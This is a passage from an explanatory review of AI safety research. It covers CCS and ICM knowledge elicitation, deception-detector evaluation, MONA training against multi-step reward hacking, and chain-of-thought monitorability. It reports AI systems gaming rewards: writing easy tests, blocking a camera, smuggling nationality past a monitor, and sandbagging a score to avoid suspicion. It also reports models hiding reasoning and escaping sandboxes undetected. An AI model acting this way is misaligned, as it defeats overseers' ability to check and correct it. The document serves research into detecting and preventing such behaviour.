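- the probe's answer: [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h

This probe answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and also to "Are cats reptiles?", because both mention an animal. Its loss is still zero.

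Theorem 2 covers probes whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. For any probe and any rule g, replacing both of the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its answer differs from g produces a new probe with the same loss, whose answers always match g. In the example above, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is still 0.01. The theorem uses a corrected confidence term that rewards probabilities near 1 as well as near 0. The original rewarded only low probabilities, for no good reason.

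The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe on a real model's activations can represent them, or that training would find them. Training on a loss with many solutions can still find the right one if truth is the easiest feature to find. What training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation algorithm, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no good argument that these favour truth. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether CCS finds knowledge.

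### Five experiments

The researchers tested T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions) and the larger Chinchilla-70B. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which they used to sort activations into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

In the first experiment, the task was to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but no better than chance with them. PCA and k-means had learned to identify the added word instead, as had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still worked, so the information about the reviews was present. The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less.

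This result is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same extra word. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may also encode combinations of features. Consider a feature that is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and 0 otherwise:

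| Extra word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two texts in each pair have opposite values, so the loss is zero, but the probe's answer depends only on the extra word. Normalisation does not remove the feature, because its average is one half for both the "positive" and the "negative" texts.

The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and stated her opinion of each review. The researchers chose these opinions at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead detect only whether the word in Alice's opinion matches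 the word at the end of the prompt, which would give the same results.

The third experiment avoided this ambiguity by not stating Alice's opinion on the final example. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, while still doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate on both, although plots showed that the change of prompt had affected the activations. The effect did not appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

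In the fourth experiment, the researchers added no distraction and varied only the instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the methods were more accurate when the prompt said to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, whether or not it attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". The differences were less systematic on the other two models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. But Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether a text is true, and careful instructions might make it do so. This experiment is therefore better evidence that CCS is unreliable than that it finds something other than truth.

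The last experiment compared the answers of CCS and PCA. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would, which suggests that the consistency loss adds little. Some of the agreement could also be because the same questions are hard for both methods.

### Whose knowledge?

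A better method might solve the problem of random words, but Farquhar and colleagues think other people's beliefs are a more lasting problem. An LLM learns to predict text by many writers, and representing what those writers believe helps it do so. Their beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, and a consistency test cannot tell the two apart.

Collin Burns had anticipated this objection in 2022. He expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features at a time, such as what a human would say and what the model believes. Computing Bill Gates's opinion on every question, for instance, is of little use to a model unless the prompt calls for it. Researchers could therefore list the candidates and use further tests to choose between them. On a question too hard for any human, the "human" feature should be close to 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident.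 Burns thought there would usually be two to eight candidates, and that even about a thousand would be manageable.

Farquhar and colleagues replied that models can represent a very large number of features, and that the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people all help to predict text on the internet. A very capable system might also represent another capable system that disagrees with it on one important point, and Burns's test on hard questions would not tell their beliefs apart.

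The experiments do not settle this disagreement. The result with Alice's stated opinion has a simpler explanation, and the result with her implied opinion depended on the method and the model. The researchers also tried to show that CCS can find the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the researchers who gave an estimate were less confident after this experiment but still thought it 90% to 95% likely that CCS can find the beliefs of others, while one thought it 75% likely.

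Five of the six authors, including Farquhar, contributed to these estimates. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. They thought a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge was very difficult to nearly impossible, and partial solutions were hard but possible.

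They had no easy alternative to offer. Labels avoid some of these problems, but researchers have no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, rather than what they think it knows.

### Removing distractions and finding better labels

Laurito and colleagues tried to fix the problem of distracting features with cluster normalisation, which averages the activations in each contrast pair, groups similar pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. In the Banana and Shed example, the unwanted feature is always 1 for the "positive" texts in the Banana cluster, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it. On Mistral-7B, the method raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%.

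When the prompt stated Alice's opinion, the method raised CCS's accuracy from 56% to 77% but barely changed PCA's. It also had almost no effect on how accuracy varied with the instructions. Laurito and colleagues say their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates, so it addresses only part of the 2023 objection.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, work with labels instead of activations. Burns is a co-author. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples and then trains the model on those labels. It looks for the labels with the highest score:

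score = α × (sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels express a single idea. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one label at a time. It occasionally accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck.

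Training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones for TruthfulQA and for checking school mathematics. In judging whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, ICM reached 80% accuracy, compared with an estimated 60% for human annotators. These results are much stronger than those of CCS, and they show that a model can sometimes learn a task better from its own labels than from people's.

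But they don't show that the labels express what the model knows. Labels based on a political group's beliefs could also be predictable and free of contradictions. Wen and colleagues showed a related limit with pairs of poems, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing connected the sun with the model's idea of a good poem. ICM can only find an idea that is already prominent in the model.

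### Testing the newer methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods against the 2023 objection. They included CCS, PCA and a method related to ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly labels examples using its earlier labels as a guide. They also trained probes on easy labelled questions about which of two numbers is larger, hoping the probes would work on harder tasks.

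The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem. Extra punctuation or a change of tense had smaller effects. The researchers then tested statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better. The exception was a combination of many PCA probes, but combining probes did not help on a similar test with online comments.

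A method can also fail because its training examples are nearly all of one kind. In one test on computer commands, at least 99% of the training examples were safe. No method that learned from those examples had an AUROC above 0.75 for separating malicious commands from safe ones. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion, so a few easy labels can help, but not reliably.

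Most methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' blog post about the work, reports that the relative of ICM marked every politically liberal answer as correct. The researchers warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, because people turn to unsupervised methods when they have no correct answers to check against. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the model, so their results don't rule out the full version of ICM.

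### Checking a deception detector

Researchers would need to test even a working detector on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have suitable examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers need to know what the model believes and intends, which is close to the information they want the detector to provide.

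One difficulty is telling whether a model is acting strategically or by reflex. In an experiment from Farquhar's later work on MONA, a model learned to get information about loan applicants' nationality past a monitor by describing some applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag this, because the model may have learned a reflex without any plan to mislead.

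Role-play causes similar confusion. In one honesty test, the prompt casts a model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and must tell the US president whether it is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as though writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts from this test, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

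A prompt may also change what the model believes. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept saying it was Qwen even when told to stop role-playing. The same instruction almost always made it drop the characters in the honesty test. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was mistaken but not deceptive.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. A detector could look for any statement that the model believes to be false, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. They could take labels from models that write out a plan to deceive, but the detector might then miss deception that a model does not put into words. They could train a false belief into a model, but they would need to check that the training had worked. Studying more natural behaviour gives the model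 more chances to act in ways that contradict what it says, but it also leaves more possible explanations for each action. A detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but no one could test this without examples of strategic deception.

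## Short-sighted training against reward hacking, from 2025

Since researchers may not be able to tell when an AI system is deceiving them, Farquhar next tried to train agents with less reason to cheat. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method meant to prevent some reward hacks even when the overseer (the person or system that judges the agent's actions during training) cannot detect them. Farquhar led the team at Google DeepMind and wrote most of the paper.

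Developers usually fix reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. This stops working once agents find strategies that people don't understand well enough to judge. The paper separates single-step hacks, such as a chatbot telling a user what they want to hear, from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps to work. MONA addresses only multi-step hacks. These can be much harder to detect, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one or lead to a situation no one has seen before.

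### Planning through the overseer's forecast

Ordinary RL trains an agent to maximise its total reward, present and future:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the current step, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns little now still becomes more likely if it tends to lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why. MONA instead trains each step only on its own reward:

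r_I + r_A

The instantaneous reward r_I is what the step earns immediately. The approval reward r_A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Say that thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, but the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones (these numbers are invented). If γ is 1, ordinary RL credits the thorough tests with 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and the easy tests with 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy.

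Theorem 3.1 in the paper expresses this in terms of control incentives. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent also has control incentives on later states and rewards. The proof uses the causal influence diagram, in which the action still affects later states, but no path of arrows leads from those states to the reward that MONA uses to train that action. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval, for instance by misleading a human overseer about what the action will do.

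Farquhar's earlier path-specific objectives also cut causal paths to the reward, but the designer needed a causal model and had to specify which part of the environment was delicate. MONA cuts every path that runs through the future, so it doesn't require such a model, but it does require an overseer who can make useful forecasts.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings they designed to make multi-step hacking easy to study. In each setting, they gave ordinary RL and MONA the same feedback. The only difference was whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

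In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another LLM judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The model earned reward when its code passed the tests it had written. It was already so good at these problems that RL would have had little to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer".

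With ordinary RL, the model learned to write simple tests and code that passed them without solving the full problem. This model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality tests kept out of training. The MONA model also tried this hack during training but was not reinforced for it.

The second setting used made-up loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

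Models trained with either method almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, but the ordinary RL model scored much higher. To check why, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and left everything else, including the correct decision, the same. The ordinary RL model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed. This showed that the ordinary RL model's decisions depended on nationality, even though it rarely triggered the monitor.

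The model might have hidden the information even without the monitor. The researchers later discovered that in one run they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were almost the same. They suspect that Gemini's earlier safety training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent pushes boxes towards a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera's view can push in both boxes. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move that doesn't put a box in subtracts 0.01. For example, pushing in one box in four moves earns 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in fifteen moves earns 2 − 0.13 = 1.87. The released version of the game allows at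 most 50 moves, so even the slowest successful hack earns 2 − 0.48 = 1.52, more than any honest strategy can.

A short-sighted agent has no reason to block the camera, because the move reduces its reward by 0.01 and the gain comes later. But pushing a box towards the hole has the same penalty, so without approval the agent would have no reason to do that either. The researchers based the approval on the future reward of a policy that pushes in one box. Suppose one move leaves that policy three moves from finishing, and a move towards the camera leaves it five moves away. The approvals are 0.98 and 0.96, so the agent heads for the hole.

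They also added random errors to the approval and extended the training horizon beyond one step. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but when the horizon was too long, the agent learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

An overseer might try to improve a forecast by seeing how things turn out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision after each rewrite, and used the copy's score as the approval. The decisions came to depend on nationality again. Training no longer rewarded the model for helping its own later self, but it did reward the model for helping the frozen copy, which scored better when a rewrite passed on the applicant's nationality.

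The paper ranks ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer produces approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Forecasts how it would finish the task itself after this action | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rejects good plans that the overseer cannot understand |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may predict high reward from a hack without pointing out that it is one |
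| Finishes the task itself in a simulator and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Uses the real outcome | The method becomes ordinary RL |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the right choice will often be to forecast how useful the action will be, assuming the agent will continue. They treat the feedback in their main experiments as this kind of approval.

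Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test approval that a program learns from examples. He confirmed, using data the original researchers had released for the camera game, that ordinary RL hacked in 91.5% of episodes and MONA in none. MONA did what the designers intended in 99.9% of episodes. Because these figures came from the original training runs, Heath checked the published result but did not independently replicate it.

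In his own pilot, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. His best run had no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. He did not repeat the experiments with language models.

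### Objections and replies

In 2014 Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents, which act according to what an overseer would approve of instead of pursuing an outcome. Farquhar and his co-authors credit him with an aim similar to MONA's. Later work on process supervision gave language models feedback on each step of a mathematical solution as well as on the final answer. But step-by-step feedback alone does not prevent multi-step hacking. In the loan and coding experiments, both MONA and ordinary RL used such feedback, and agents trained with ordinary RL still hacked because that training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

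MONA also resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge one response at a time. The researchers agree and consider short-sightedness a safety advantage of that training. MONA can also use rewards from the environment and look a limited number of steps ahead, so it covers a range of methods between training on ratings and ordinary RL.

Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, partly because a model might learn to plan for itself as it runs. It could then pursue long-term goals even though its training optimized only one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA doesn't guarantee against this. MONA removes the incentive that RL creates for multi-step hacks, but a model may acquire goals or a "character" from other training and pursue such hacks anyway. Theorem 3.1 doesn't rule this out because it concerns what the training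 rewards.

Training with MONA can also reduce performance. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players thought the program's 37th move was a blunder, but it proved brilliant. An overseer would not have predicted the move's value, so a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The researchers reply that Go has an exact definition of winning. Where the reward is imperfect, a strategy that no one understands may score well because it is brilliant or because the reward is wrong, and people may not be able to tell which.

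Farquhar and his coauthors argue that MONA can still produce superhuman agents, because judging a plan is easier than inventing and carrying it out. The agent could also explain its proposals before the overseer scores them, though this would give it more opportunity to mislead the overseer.

The model can still hack the reward within a single step. In the coding task, it can write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers consider single steps easier to check, and advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Steps might have to be short for a very capable agent, but the required length is unknown.

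Fixing single-step hacks can also conflict with MONA. In 2025, another group proposed reducing flattery in chatbots by showing raters the simulated consequences of each response. This makes it harder for a bad answer to look good, but it also makes approval depend on outcomes, which is how hacking returned in the loan task.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were limited and developers could still detect and fix most hacks. They recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. There, they compared training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which can leave behind the bacteria that are hardest to kill.

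### Reward-seeking in newer models

Later evidence suggests that some models aim for high scores, rather than only reaching them by chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to measure directly, because a model that pursues reward and one that pursues its developers' intent behave identically when the grader rewards the right thing.

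The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewarded. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken its promise at a rate near 87% before training on any of the documents, so the main effect came from the documents about rewarding honesty, which made it break the promise much less often.

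Højmark and colleagues also cite an incident that Anthropic reported, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This resembles the multi-step hacking that Farquhar and colleagues expected from more capable agents, so the argument for their 2025 advice is now weaker.

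Højmark and colleagues did not test MONA. Theorem 3.1 implies that MONA would remove a reward-seeking agent's training incentive to set up later rewards, but the agent could still gain by working out what the overseer wants to see in the current step. MONA also would not necessarily remove reward-seeking that the model had already learned in ordinary RL.

### Farquhar's team in 2026

Farquhar remains on DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. They present MONA as an alternative to their main work on oversight, which tries to help weak overseers judge stronger systems. Most of that effort now goes into debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The summary lists no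 new MONA experiments and no use of MONA in Gemini.

The team used to avoid working on Gemini's immediate alignment problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will greatly speed up AI research that progress on current models will carry over to those systems. If those systems arrive soon, they may be Gemini models. The team has studied which parts of training give Gemini its safety properties, and has tried to instil good traits by training it on invented documents, the technique that Højmark and colleagues used to change beliefs.

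Shah and Farquhar also want to preserve readable chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Critics had said this text often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model does not need to write anything down. A hard task requires written reasoning, so reading it should give a monitor useful information. They acknowledge that the argument shows only that the information must be in the text, not that people can understand it. In practice, models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human text.

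The argument weakens as models learn to do harder tasks without written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, find that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

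In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue. They found that models that are better at basic text prediction can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that RL can increase models' control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can catch bad behaviour.

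A model's written reasoning may not reveal what a monitor needs to know, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from why it gave a particular answer. A model might have to write out the steps without revealing the reason. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that badly specified rewards, which cause reward hacking, can also make written reasoning less useful to a monitor.

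If written reasoning stops being useful, Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on AI control, which uses monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm from a misaligned system. The UK institute also tested a monitor with access only to a model's actions. It told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. These figures are for a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and they exclude the many runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.
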